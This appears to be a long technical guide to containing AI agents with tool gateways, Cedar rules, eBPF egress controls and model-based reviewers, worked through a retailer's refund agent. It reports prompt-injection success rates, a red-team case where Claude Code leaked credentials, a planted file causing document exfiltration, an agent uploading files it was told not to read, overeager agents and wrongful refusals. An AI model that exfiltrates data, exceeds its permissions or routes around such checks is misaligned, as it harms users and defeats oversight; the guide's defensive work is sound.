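Argus did well when an attack required something unusual, such as running an unexpected program or sending out credentials. In the three groups where such signs were clearest, at least 73% of attacks failed with every model. It did badly when an attack used the same operations as the task, such as reading files, searching or fetching web pages. In those groups, only 20% to 46.7% of attacks failed, except with Claude Opus 4.7. The fixed checks have little to distinguish these attacks from normal work, so the outcome depends mostly on the auditor. A small group of six attacks probed Argus's own authorization rules. Three of the six succeeded with every model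 except Claude Opus 4.7, at least as many as without Argus.

Argus did worst against attacks placed in the user's own request, where 14 of 15 succeeded with GPT-5.1. These attacks are outside Argus's stated scope because it treats the user's text as trusted. That makes it a poor fit for the retailer's customer-service agent, since a customer could authorize an action just by asking for it. It suits agents that take requests from the retailer's staff, provided the staff read any outside material before pasting it into a request.

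Even so, Argus compares well with CaMeL, a stricter design. On the same attacks with GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped 54.8%, but the agent completed 77.0% of its tasks, compared with 98.2% under Argus.

### Scores inside gateway rules

The gateway can use a model in a narrower way. AWS lets its gateway rules use Bedrock Guardrails, a set of classifiers that look for hostile instructions, harmful content and private data. A classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, and the rule compares the score with a threshold. The retailer could block abusive messages to customers like this, with shortened names:

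```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_message", resource)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::ContentFilter(["HATE"], [context.input.text])
    ["HATE"].confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.2"))
};
```

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes enforcement as deterministic and Guardrails as an "information provider" for the rules. Both descriptions can be true if the Guardrails score counts as part of the request, as the current time must for the 90-day rule. This rule always refuses a request with a score of 0.3. But an abusive message may not score above 0.2, and the same message may get a different score the next time.

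In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) found that a rule with a threshold of 0.2 blocked the same violent Japanese sentence in three of four attempts. Jinno suspects that the score varied around the threshold. Four attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but one miss shows that the outcome can change even when the text and the rule stay the same.

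AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* warns that a low threshold blocks legitimate requests and a high one may let threats through. It recommends recording scores on real traffic for days or weeks, without blocking anything, and then comparing them with a sample that people have labelled. The retailer can then estimate how often the rule will be wrong.

Jinno also found that the gateway refuses a request if it can't evaluate a Guardrails rule. This is safer than skipping the rule, as Cedar usually does when a rule produces an error. But it also means a badly written rule can block everything, as one of Jinno's did for every ordinary request to one of two model providers.

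### Models that may only refuse

The effect on the guarantee depends on whether a model can overrule the fixed rules. Let *F* be the set of calls that the fixed rules allow and *M* the set that the model approves. If a call needs both approvals, then

allowed = *F* ∩ *M* ⊆ *F*

The model can only shrink the set of allowed calls. The message rule above works this way because it is a forbid rule. If a planted instruction causes the model to approve a $5,000 refund, the $500 limit still blocks it, as it would without a model.

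If either approval is enough, then

allowed = *F* ∪ *M*

Now the $5,000 refund goes through, and the agent's safety depends on the model's judgment. Argus works this way for the operations it sends to the auditor.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states the guarantee for fixed rules as a theorem. If the check is deterministic, contains no language model and covers every action, then no output from the agent's model can cause an action that the check denies. Adding a model that can only refuse actions preserves this guarantee, because the theorem still applies to the fixed rules. Once a model can grant permission, the check no longer meets the condition that it contain no language model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) states the same principle for agents that improve themselves: "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never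 the reverse."

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) checks tool calls against fixed rules. When the rules return a warning about a call or flag it for human review, a model can give a second opinion, and the system keeps the more severe verdict. The model can therefore turn a warning into a block, but it can't clear a call flagged for review.

The guarantee is only as strong as the fixed rules behind it. Jinno's test setup permits every request and then forbids those to which the classifier gives a high score, so the classifier is the only check. The retailer should therefore keep its narrow permit rules when it adds a classifier.

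A model that is only allowed to refuse can still block legitimate work. An angry but reasonable customer might trigger the filter, and an attacker might write text to make it refuse. The retailer then loses time instead of money, and a person can review the refusals.

### Answers from a fixed list, and a ceiling

Some designs let a model grant permission but restrict how it does so. In Ma and colleagues' system, the model answers five multiple-choice questions about each call, such as whether the user's request justifies the arguments, and a fixed policy turns the answers into a decision. For the transfer to Eve, the model should answer that the request doesn't justify the recipient, and the policy then blocks the transfer. The model answers two of the questions from the user's request alone, so planted text can't affect those answers.

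Having a model answer questions and a policy decide from the answers made decisions 31% more consistent than asking a model directly for a verdict. No malicious call ran in tests with five kinds of attack on seven sets of tasks. The policy gives the same decision for the same answers. The arrangement therefore makes a model's errors rarer and easier to trace, but the policy still permits a bad call if the model gets the relevant answers wrong.

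*APPA* (2026) limits the damage instead. When the fixed rules would refuse a call, a person, another rule or a model may approve that exact call, but only within limits that the operator has declared in advance. If *C* is the set of calls within those limits, then

allowed = *F* ∪ (*M* ∩ *C*) ⊆ *F* ∪ *C*

The retailer could let a model approve refunds of up to $800 when a customer has a good reason. A mistaken approval could then cost at most $800, and the retailer can decide beforehand whether it could bear that loss. The fixed cap on each session's total would still have to apply.

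### The case for letting a model grant permission

Without a model, the decision often falls to a person who has stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that nearly half have written rules that let the agent run almost any command. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting its own product, but the gap is still large. Tiredness explains part of it, since the testers' refusal rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

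*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent. In its example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer therefore cut interruptions from 720 to three, which makes long unattended tasks practical.

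Using a model to help decide introduces a known rate of mistakes. OpenAI's reviewer caught 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection in synthetic tests, but only 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent went too far on its own. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. The rates also depend on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an earlier version of Anthropic's classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found it missed far more than the 17% Anthropic had reported, partly because it didn't check file edits.

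Better models will reduce these rates, but *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that a lower rate is a different kind of assurance from a gate that blocks a known forbidden action every time. Anthropic's classifier should never approve certain categories of action, such as sending secrets outside. But this ban is only as reliable as the classifier's ability to recognise those actions.

The retailer has no reason to let a model approve refunds above the fixed limit, because a person can handle the few that need an exception. An agent that compares couriers for the purchasing team is a better candidate for model approval, since nobody can list every website it will need. If the retailer runs that agent in a separate pod, with no customer data and no route to the payment service, a wrong approval may waste time but can't result in a refund or leak a customer's address.

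## How are these controls deployed in practice?

Many products for containing AI agents control connections without eBPF. They put the agent in its own network namespace and make a proxy the only way out. As with eBPF, connections to destinations that aren't on the allowlist fail. But the proxy has to keep running for any traffic to get through, while an eBPF program can keep working after its loader exits.

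### eBPF at Meta

Meta uses eBPF to confine untrusted code, which can run during AI model training or when a model answers prompts, as Wisehart explained in *BpfJailer* (2025), a talk for Linux developers. This code runs on the same internal network as sensitive services. Meta runs it in microVMs, small virtual machines with their own kernels. The program that runs a microVM is an ordinary process on the host machine, and BpfJailer confines that process with eBPF programs at the host kernel's security hooks. These programs can block its access to the network, files and other processes.

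Wisehart's slides describe how Meta keeps a microVM confined from the start. A launcher puts itself in a BpfJailer jail, then becomes the program that runs the microVM. Anything that program starts inherits the jail. However, a BpfJailer outage can stop new microVMs from starting.

The slides also list AI agents among the programs that Meta jails. On development servers, every user gets one policy, and agents get a second policy on top of it. An agent needs to do most of what a developer does, so its jail has to be looser than a microVM's.

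Meta changed two parts of BpfJailer's design after using it. At first, each program had to request entry to the jail, which was brittle because older and open-source programs were hard to adapt. BpfJailer can now also select programs by their file or cgroup. Meta is also removing the service that manages the rules, because an attacker could target it. On some machines, the eBPF programs now load at boot, and the loader then exits. Nobody can remove or upgrade them without a restart, which protects the controls but delays urgent fixes.

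Wisehart reports that BpfJailer causes no measurable slowdown on any type of workload. This is Meta's own assessment, but Meta has reason to care about slowdowns because it runs BpfJailer across most of its infrastructure.

### Proxies and namespaces

NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source sandbox for agents, runs them in a network namespace whose only route leads to a proxy, so according to NVIDIA, a program that ignores its proxy settings still can't reach anything else. The proxy refuses a connection unless a rule lists the host, the port and the calling program. It records a hash of each program's file on first use and refuses later connections if the file has changed. OpenShell restricts file access with Landlock and system calls with seccomp, so the operator doesn't have to load any eBPF programs.

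NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* explains that OpenShell's gateway stores the policies and sends them to the sandboxes, so it isn't a tool gateway. A supervisor in each sandbox starts the agent and enforces the rules.

If the agent tries to reach an unlisted destination, OpenShell blocks the connection and asks the operator to approve it. An approval lasts until somebody deletes the sandbox.

#### Red Hat

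Red Hat ships OpenShell as a developer preview, an early release for testing, with version 3.5 of its OpenShift AI platform. Red Hat recommends four more layers around the sandbox: rules on connections and web requests, content checks, adversarial testing, and signed software images.

Red Hat promises boundaries that the operating system enforces and a model can't negotiate. This fairly describes the limits on files, system calls and network routes. The rules on web requests run in the proxy, an ordinary program, so they depend on it working correctly.

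When OpenShell's proxy refuses an agent's connection, the agent learns which rule is missing and can submit a narrow request to add it. A developer outside the sandbox then approves or rejects the request. OpenShell can skip this review for changes that seem low-risk if they pass four automatic tests. One test checks whether the change would let a program use a credential at a destination where it couldn't before.

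As Red Hat describes them, the four tests concern credentials, internal addresses and traffic that the proxy can't inspect. They don't check whether customer data should go to a new outside website, so the retailer should have a person approve every request from a pod that holds such data.

#### Microsoft and Docker

Microsoft Foundry, a service that hosts agents, added outbound rules as a preview in September 2026. Imam's *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that needs two services, for which the operator allows both host names and denies everything else. The rules are set in the agent's definition rather than in its code, so they also apply when a helper library opens a connection. The connections that Foundry itself needs stay open. Microsoft advises against using the preview in production. Its description of what the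 rules do doesn't depend on eBPF.

A hosted agent in Foundry runs in a microVM. According to Microsoft, the agent's own connections leave through the microVM's network interface, while its tool calls go through a separate proxy, so an operator should test both routes. Microsoft can send outgoing traffic from another product, its SRE Agent, through the customer's firewalls.

Docker's governance product controls an agent's access to the network, files, credentials and MCP tools, as Roy and Narang describe in *AI Agent Governance*. It enforces network rules at the agent's sandbox boundary. Operators write the tool rules in Cedar. Docker's *MCP policy reference* states that these rules cover tool calls but not tool listings, so an agent may see a tool it can't use.

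### Joining the two layers

An operator with separate rules for connections and tool calls has to keep them consistent. If the retailer moves its tool gateway to a new address but forgets to update the connection rules, every tool call will fail.

#### Tigera: one language, two places

Tigera, a company that sells network security for Kubernetes, writes both sets of rules in Cedar. According to Tigera's *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents*, its software translates the rules that the kernel can enforce into eBPF programs and leaves the others at the gateway. The retailer's rules would divide like this:

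| Rule | Where it runs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connect only to the gateway, the model provider and the DNS server | Kernel | It covers every program in the pod |
| Read only the returns folder | Kernel | Scripts open files without calling a tool |
| Refund less than $500 | Gateway | The gateway can read the amount |
| Refund only the customer's own orders | Gateway | The gateway knows who the customer is |

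Tigera claims that the policy a team writes is the policy that runs everywhere. This is true only if the translator that turns the policy into eBPF programs is correct, so the translator becomes part of the trusted computing base. Cedar Analysis can find mistakes in the policy, but it doesn't check the eBPF programs.

Tigera's example shows why the result needs testing. It forbids connections except to approved hosts, but contains no rule permitting any. Cedar denies by default, so the agent couldn't reach even the approved hosts unless another rule allowed it. The example also identifies destinations by name, so the software has to keep their addresses up to date in the kernel.

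#### Leash: linking calls to their effects

StrongDM's *Leash* (2025) is an open-source tool that runs a coding agent in one container and a monitor in another. The monitor applies Cedar rules to files, connections and MCP tool calls. According to StrongDM's *Agent Security Charter*, eBPF programs at the kernel's security hooks cover files, programs and connections, while a proxy decrypts web traffic and reads tool calls. StrongDM says Leash applies its rules before a connection opens.

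Leash also links each tool call to the files and connections that the monitor records. This would help the retailer investigate an incident, because the gateway and kernel logs record calls and connections separately. Leash automatically passes API keys for common model providers to the agent, so the connection rules also need to limit where the agent could send those keys.

#### mcpguard-dynamic: limiting the tool itself

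A gateway can approve a tool call, but it doesn't control what the tool's code does next. In May 2026, Meta released mcpguard-dynamic, an eBPF sandbox that limits which files, programs and destinations an MCP tool may use. It can reapply its policy for each call.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven configurations with a tool that tried to send data to an unlisted host. The three configurations without eBPF let the transfer through in all nine trials, while the four with eBPF blocked it in all 12, though the number of trials is small.

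A rule that restricts destinations doesn't limit what a tool sends to the destinations it allows. Aun and colleagues address this by running each call in fresh copies of the tool, where each copy receives only the data its destination is allowed to receive. They detected no unauthorized disclosure in 153 attack runs. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 ms.

The products check connections in these places:

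| Product | Where it checks connections | Uses eBPF? |
|---|---|---|
| BpfJailer | Host kernel | Yes |
| mcpguard-dynamic | Kernel, around each tool | Yes |
| Leash | Kernel and a proxy | Yes |
| Tigera | Kernel | Yes |
| OpenShell, including Red Hat's version | Proxy outside the agent's network namespace | No |
| Microsoft Foundry | The hosted agent's runtime | Not specified |
| Docker | Boundary of the sandbox | Not specified |

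### A gateway in operation at PayPal

Vendors say little about how their systems behave under heavy use, but the payments company PayPal has published more detail about its own. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes a gateway between PayPal's users and the AI models they call. It controls model calls instead of tool calls, but much like the retailer's gateway, it identifies the caller, applies a policy and attaches a credential that the caller never receives.

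PayPal built the gateway on Envoy, an open-source proxy, without relying on eBPF. A separate service makes the access decisions. In September 2026, the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses, and handled about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models. PayPal reports 99.999% availability, which would mean about five minutes of downtime a year.

The engineers measured the added delay with simulated users and a simulated model that always took 110 ms:

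| Requests per second | Median delay (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,137 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| 2,257 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Both tests used two gateway instances with four virtual processors each. Doubling the load didn't change the delay, so the gateway wasn't close to its limit. Real requests may take longer because the simulated users all shared one credential, which the gateway kept in memory, and the measurement left out the time spent processing the model's reply.

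PayPal also decided in advance how the gateway should respond to each kind of fault:

| Fault | Response |
|---|---|
| The decision service is down | Refuse the request |
| An access rule causes an error | Refuse the request |
| A spending rule causes an error | Refuse the request, or only log the error if the rule is on trial |
| A new policy fails to load | Keep the last working version |
| The configuration is invalid at start-up | Don't start |
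| The metrics service is down | Let traffic continue |

Keeping the last working policy prevents a faulty update from causing an outage, but it also keeps old permissions in force. The retailer therefore needs an alert when an update fails. The behavior in the last row makes sense for usage statistics, but the retailer may prefer to refuse a refund that it can't log.

*Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that PayPal's tool gateway connects more than 100 MCP servers with over 2,000 tools and can limit each user to some of the servers. At that scale, operators need rules for groups of tools, because writing and maintaining a rule for each tool would take too long.

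### What the NSA recommends

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns that the protocol makes authorization optional and leaves most logging decisions to developers. A system's security therefore depends on how its operator sets it up.

The NSA recommends limiting outgoing traffic with a filtering proxy that allows only specific URLs and HTTP methods, or alternatively with a data loss prevention system, which searches the traffic for sensitive content. The retailer's eBPF program meets only part of this recommendation, because it restricts destinations but can't read URLs or methods.

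The NSA advises operators to treat every tool execution as potentially high-risk, run each tool in a sandbox, and explicitly deny it access to any files or internal networks it doesn't need. For Linux, the agency suggests seccomp and the access-control systems AppArmor and SELinux, none of which requires operators to write eBPF programs.

Logs should record every tool and model call, with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The NSA wants these records to feed into the organization's existing security monitoring, so that staff notice unusual calls. Such a log would contain the details of the retailer's customers, so the retailer should limit who can read it.

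The NSA also recommends regular scans for unapproved MCP servers. The retailer's gateway can't check calls to a server that a team has set up elsewhere on the network.

### A rollout for the retailer's agent

The retailer starts by listing what the agent needs. The pod connects to the tool gateway, the model provider and the cluster's DNS server. Scripts had also been contacting the courier directly, but the retailer can turn parcel tracking into a tool behind the gateway and remove that route. The gateway then offers three tools:

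| Tool | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Look up an order | The order belongs to the customer in the token |
| Refund an order | The same, with an amount below $500, an order no more than 90 days old, and no more than $2,000 per session |
| Track a parcel | The parcel belongs to one of the customer's orders |

#### Log first

In log-only mode, a check works out its decision and records it, but allows everything. The retailer's eBPF program needs only a small change:

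```
if there is no entry:
    record the process, destination and time
    return 1      (allow during the trial)
```

The gateway can do the same in AgentCore's log-only mode. Neither check protects anything during the trial, so the retailer replays past conversations against copies of its order database and payment service.

The trial has to be long enough to include rare events. Suppose one conversation in 200 needs a destination that the retailer has forgotten. The chance that 500 conversations all miss it is

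0.995^500 ≈ 0.08,

or 8%. With 1,000 conversations, the chance falls below 1%. Monthly jobs and certificate renewals may not appear in any number of customer conversations, so somebody has to look for those separately.

A person should review each request that the checks would have refused. If the retailer automatically allowed every destination in the log, it could allow one that an agent contacted during the trial because of a planted instruction.

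#### Attach the rules before the agent starts

If a service attaches the rules only after it detects a new pod, the agent can connect freely for a short time. The retailer can avoid this by delaying the harness until the rules are in place, as ContractWarden does. Meta's launcher also avoids it, by entering the jail before it runs the microVM.

#### Switch to enforcement

The retailer can enforce the rules in one pod first and move the others over once that pod works normally. PayPal similarly tries new rules on a small group of users. A separate setting determines whether the rules only log or also block.

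Limits on totals need extra care because a new one can block someone as soon as it takes effect. PayPal's spending rules, for example, count what a user has already spent in the current period. If the retailer introduced a daily refund limit at noon and counted the same way, a customer who had already received more than the limit that morning would be blocked immediately.

The change from logging to blocking is also easy to miss. OpenShell's rules on web requests start in "audit" mode, which logs violations but still forwards the requests, so a team that forbids deletions and never changes the mode will log them without blocking them. NVIDIA recommends starting with "audit" and switching to "enforce" after checking the rules.

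Microsoft's sample policy for the invoice agent doesn't block any connections at first, because its outbound rules have their own mode, which is set to "Audit". A reviewer skimming the file could easily think the policy was already enforcing those rules, because the file also contains the word "Deny" and applies "Blocking" to the wider policy.

Roy and Narang describe a more serious case from July 2026. A researcher tested Grok Build, a coding agent, on a 12 GB project and found that it was uploading the project in the background. About 5.1 GiB had left the machine by the time the researcher stopped recording. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting didn't stop the uploads. In a follow-up test, the agent also uploaded files that the researcher had told it not to read. The uploads stopped after a server-side change on July 13.

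The uploads went to Google's cloud storage. A connection check would have blocked them unless that service was on its allowlist, regardless of the agent's own settings. An operator who needs the service for other work would also have to control which storage accounts the agent can use.

#### Test that refusals happen

The retailer can test its checks with harmless requests from inside the pod:

| Test | Expected result |
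|---|---|
| Connect to the tool gateway | Succeeds |
| Connect from a script to the retailer's own test server, which isn't on the list | Fails, and the server receives nothing |
| Repeat from a program that the script starts | Fails |
| Repeat over IPv6 and UDP | Fails |
| Refund $499 on a recent order | Succeeds |
| Refund $500 on the same order | Fails, and the payment service receives nothing |
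| Request a refund while the order database is off | Fails |
| Call any tool while the policy engine is off | Fails |

The two tests in which the request should succeed are as important as the others, because a check that refused every request would pass all the others. For the tests in which the request should be refused, the retailer should look at the test server and the payment service as well as the log, because a "denied" log entry doesn't prove that nothing happened.

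PayPal's logs failed in a similar way. Envoy was discarding information from the decision service because a setting didn't list it as allowed, so the log columns for that information were empty even though requests worked normally. Only a test with a real copy of Envoy exposed the fault.

The retailer should repeat these tests after any change to the rules, the kernel or the container. They take minutes to run, and a failed test can stop a release automatically.

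### What it costs to run

**Needless refusals** can add up even when they are rare. Suppose the gateway wrongly refuses one legitimate call in 1,000, and a typical conversation takes 20 calls. The share of conversations with at least one wrong refusal is

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02,

or 2%. At 5,000 conversations a day, about 100 customers would run into a wrong refusal. If each takes a member of staff five minutes to sort out, that is more than eight hours of work a day. The retailer should therefore track wrong refusals as closely as successful attacks.

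**Rule upkeep** continues for as long as the agent runs, because providers change their addresses and teams add tools. OpenShell's check on program files can also block a program that was legitimately updated while the sandbox was running. Its rules on files and system calls stay fixed for the life of a sandbox, so a team has to create a new sandbox to change them. PayPal reduces this work by tagging models, for example with the vendor's name, and writing rules for the tags. Existing rules then apply automatically to a new model once it is tagged. Somebody still has to check the tags, because a wrong one can give a model the wrong permissions.

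The software behind the rules also needs maintenance. PayPal's system has about 52,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The retailer's own eBPF program is far smaller, but a company without kernel engineers may find a proxy easier to maintain.

**Kernel requirements** vary with the mechanism. BPF-LSM needs Linux 5.7 or later and, according to slides from MCP Dev Summit, a kernel built with a particular option. BpfJailer's rules on file paths need Linux 6.9. Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, so updating the container doesn't change the kernel. The retailer should check every type of machine where Kubernetes might place the pod, and set the launcher not to start the agent where the feature is missing.

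Failing closed causes **outages**. If a policy service is available 99.9% of the time, it's down for almost nine hours a year, and the agent can't use its tools while it's down. Running two copies in separate locations helps, as long as one faulty update can't break both. PayPal starts a full set of new copies of its decision service before it stops the old ones, because every request depends on that service.

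The retailer's connection check is less exposed to this problem. Its list of three addresses is already in the kernel, so if the loader stops, the eBPF program can keep allowing and refusing connections, though changes to the list have to wait. The tool gateway has no such protection, so during an outage the harness should pass customers to staff instead of retrying their refunds.

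## What can the two layers guarantee together, and what can they not?

The retailer's connection check and tool gateway together support a guarantee with three conditions:

1. Every relevant action meets a check.
2. The agent can't alter the checks.
3. The rules say what the retailer intended.

If the first two hold, the agent can cause only effects that the rules allow. If the third holds too, the rules allow only what the retailer meant to allow:

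effects ⊆ allowed ⊆ intended

None of the conditions concerns the model, so the guarantee is the same whether the model works well, misreads an order or follows a stranger's instructions. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states a similarly conditional guarantee for another gate, which holds if the policy is correct, mediation is complete and the record of what influenced each value is cautious.

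Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise that shows why a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model is useful. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. The agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier had little to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as egress controls, work in this situation.

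The chance of an unintended effect is at most the sum of the chances that each condition fails. If each of the three conditions had, for example, a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the total would be at most 3%, however often the model made mistakes. An operator would struggle to estimate the real figures.

### Every relevant action has to meet a check

The researcher Alcides Fonseca built a tool gateway called Fronteira and then lost faith in it. *The layer the agent cannot reach* (2026), a post on a blog written by an AI agent, quotes his account from October 2026. Fronteira translated English rules into a small formal language and checked every MCP call against them. It could also stop private data that the agent had read through one tool from leaving through another.

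But the harnesses Fonseca used could also open files, browse the web and call outside services without going through Fronteira. Fonseca wrote, "I no longer believe in MCP proxies as security boundaries for agents."

In one case, Fonseca asked a coding agent to copy web server settings from another project. The change accidentally exposed an access token for an email service, and spammers sent mail through Fonseca's account until Fonseca noticed. The agent had made no MCP call, so Fronteira had nothing to check. An egress rule wouldn't have helped either, because the agent only edited a file. The remedy is to keep such files out of the agent's reach.

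Fonseca's conclusion is right for a gateway that the agent can bypass. But the retailer's pod has no other route to the payment service, so every refund has to go through the gateway. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* also argues for controls beyond the gateway, including on outgoing traffic.

#### Four places for a check

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes a specification for systems that check agents' actions and compares four places to put the check:

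| | Tool gateway | Code inside the harness | eBPF in the kernel | Hook from the agent's vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator must control | Network | Agent's code | Host machine | Only the policy |
| Resistance to bypass | High | Medium | Very high | Depends on the vendor |
| Information about what an action means | High | Very high | Low | Depends on the vendor |
| Information about the session so far | Limited | Full | None | Depends on the vendor |
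| Sufficient alone under AARM | Yes | Yes | No | If the hooks are good enough |

These ratings are one author's judgments. The gateway's "high" resistance rating depends on the network sending all tool traffic through it, which was not true of Fronteira. Errico acknowledges that a gateway misses direct web requests, database connections, local files and shell commands.

The "none" for eBPF is too pessimistic. ActPlane and ContractWarden label processes to block an agent from sending data out after reading sensitive files, although Errico writes that the kernel can't determine whether this is happening. The kernel can't determine whether the user wanted the data sent, so Errico is still right that eBPF alone isn't enough. Errico recommends it as a backstop behind a check that can interpret the action.

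The retailer's two checks depend on each other more closely than the word "backstop" suggests:

| Attempted action | Connection check | Tool gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $42 through the gateway | Allows the connection | Allows the refund |
| Refund $700 through the gateway | Allows the connection | Refuses the refund |
| Contact the payment service directly | Refuses | Receives nothing |
| Send order data to an unlisted server | Refuses | Receives nothing |

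The retailer needs the gateway to allow some refunds and refuse others, and the connection check to be sure that the gateway has checked every refund.

The retailer can test this condition by checking that every refund in the payment service's accounts matches an "allow" in the gateway's log. A refund without a match means something has another route to the payment service.

#### Agents on someone else's machines

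If the retailer's staff use an assistant that runs entirely on its vendor's servers, the retailer controls neither the kernel nor the network around it. Errico addresses this with a hook that sends each proposed action to the retailer's policy service and waits for a decision before the assistant acts. The retailer must still trust the vendor to call the hook every time. If the vendor offers no such hook, the retailer can still check calls to its own tools, but not what the assistant does elsewhere.

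Errico treats tools as only partially trusted, because the gateway may correctly allow a $42 refund that the payment service then pays twice due to a bug.

### The agent must not be able to alter the checks

Code inside the harness has the most information about what the agent is doing, but it runs in the same program as the software it is meant to control, so a bug there could let a tool run unchecked. The retailer's loader, eBPF program and gateway avoid this problem because they all run outside the pod.

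The files that configure a check need the same protection. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several flaws in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In one, the program read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. The fix was to ignore those settings until the user agreed. The retailer's launcher should take its settings only from the retailer's deployment system, never from a folder that the agent or an outsider can write to.

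A service that can grant exceptions can in effect change the rules. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, so a careless approval can let a command run without the sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had no component that could grant such an exception. The retailer could similarly accept changes to its list of destinations only through a reviewed release.

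### The rules have to say what was intended

Claude Cowork's list of allowed destinations included Anthropic's own servers because the agent needed to reach them. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could lead the agent to upload a user's documents to someone else's account on those servers. The check worked as written, because the destination was on the list. Anthropic had meant to allow only the user's own traffic, but the rule allowed traffic for any account.

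Anthropic now treats allowing a domain as allowing every function available there. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

The retailer's list has the same weakness, because the entry for the model provider also allows traffic to other customers' accounts. The retailer could send model requests through a gateway like PayPal's, which attaches the company's own credential, and remove the provider from the pod's list. The pod would then connect only to the retailer's own services.

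Rules can also refuse actions they were meant to allow. The blog post describing Fronteira reports that a check refused 249 commands in three days from a Claude Code user's agents, which were supposed to stay inside one folder. According to the user, none of the commands targeted anything outside it. The check judged the form of each command, but the user cared about which files it would change. Where possible, a rule should test a command's effect directly.

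### What a monitor can enforce

Even if all three conditions hold, there are goals that no monitor can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider considered monitors that watch one run of a program and stop it before it breaks a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens.

A monitor observes only the steps taken so far. It has to stop a bad run after a finite number of steps, and it can't let a violation pass because a later step might make up for it. A policy is therefore enforceable only if every run that breaks it reaches a point after which no later step can make the run comply. A $700 refund is such a point, since no later step changes the fact that the agent made it.

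The result divides the retailer's goals as follows:

| Goal | Can such a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|
| No refund reaches $500 | Yes, by refusing the call |
| Refunds in a session never exceed $2,000 | Yes, by keeping a total |
| Every customer with a broken item eventually gets a refund | No, because the refund could always still come |
| Every such customer gets a refund within 24 hours | No; it can notice a missed deadline, but stopping the agent doesn't produce a refund |
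| No message depends on another customer's data | Not exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule |

The last goal is difficult because it concerns more than one run. To determine whether a message depends on an address, the monitor would have to compare the message with what the agent would have written if the address had been different. Labels let the monitor check instead whether the process has read the address file, which is a stricter test but one it can apply.

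Schneider's monitors can only stop a run, but a gateway that edits requests, like the one Millstone and colleagues built, can also remove a secret from a reply and let the rest through. It can't correct a poor answer unless someone has specified what the correct answer is.

Perfect enforcement does not guarantee useful work, because an agent that does nothing breaks no safety rule. In Santos-Grueiro's test on 400 coding tasks, no unauthorized effect got past the gate, but the agents safely completed only 231 of the tasks (58%). Santos-Grueiro treats the quality of the work separately, because a code change can be authorized and still be wrong.

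The retailer's agent could likewise refuse a customer who deserves a refund, pick the wrong one of that customer's orders or explain the returns policy badly without breaking a rule at either check. To find such failures, the retailer needs to have people review a sample of conversations and to set an alert for returns that have waited too long.

### The most the agent can pay out

A safety rule guarantees a limit, but the limit may be higher than its author expects. The retailer caps refunds at $2,000 per session. With 50 sessions a day, the rules still permit

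50 × $2,000 = $100,000

in refunds each day. At 5,000 sessions a day, the figure used earlier to estimate wrong refusals, they permit $10 million. The cap is working correctly in both cases, but it doesn't limit the number of sessions, and customers can start as many as they like.

The retailer therefore needs a second limit that spans sessions. If refunds on its busiest day last year came to $6,000, it could set a daily total of $8,000:

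| Limits in force | Most the agent can refund in a day of 50 sessions |
|---|---|
| Less than $500 per refund | No fixed limit |
| Also $2,000 per session | $100,000 |
| Also $1,000 per customer per day, with 50 different customers | $50,000 |
| Also $8,000 per day in total | $8,000 |

As with the daily limit per customer, the payment service should keep this total, and check and update it in a single step.

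A shared limit can also delay valid refunds. If mistaken refunds used up the $8,000 in the morning, customers with valid claims would have to wait for staff in the afternoon. The $1,000 limit per customer reduces this risk too, since no single customer can use more than an eighth of the total. An alert at $4,000 would give staff time to step in. Without one, a fault that went unnoticed for five days could cost $40,000.

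The gateway could also reduce the loss on each order. It already looks up the order's age, so it could look up the price too and refuse any refund above what the customer paid, minus any earlier refunds. The agent could then no longer refund $480 on a $42 kettle. It could still refund a kettle that works, because preventing that requires someone to examine the kettle.

### An allowed channel can always carry information

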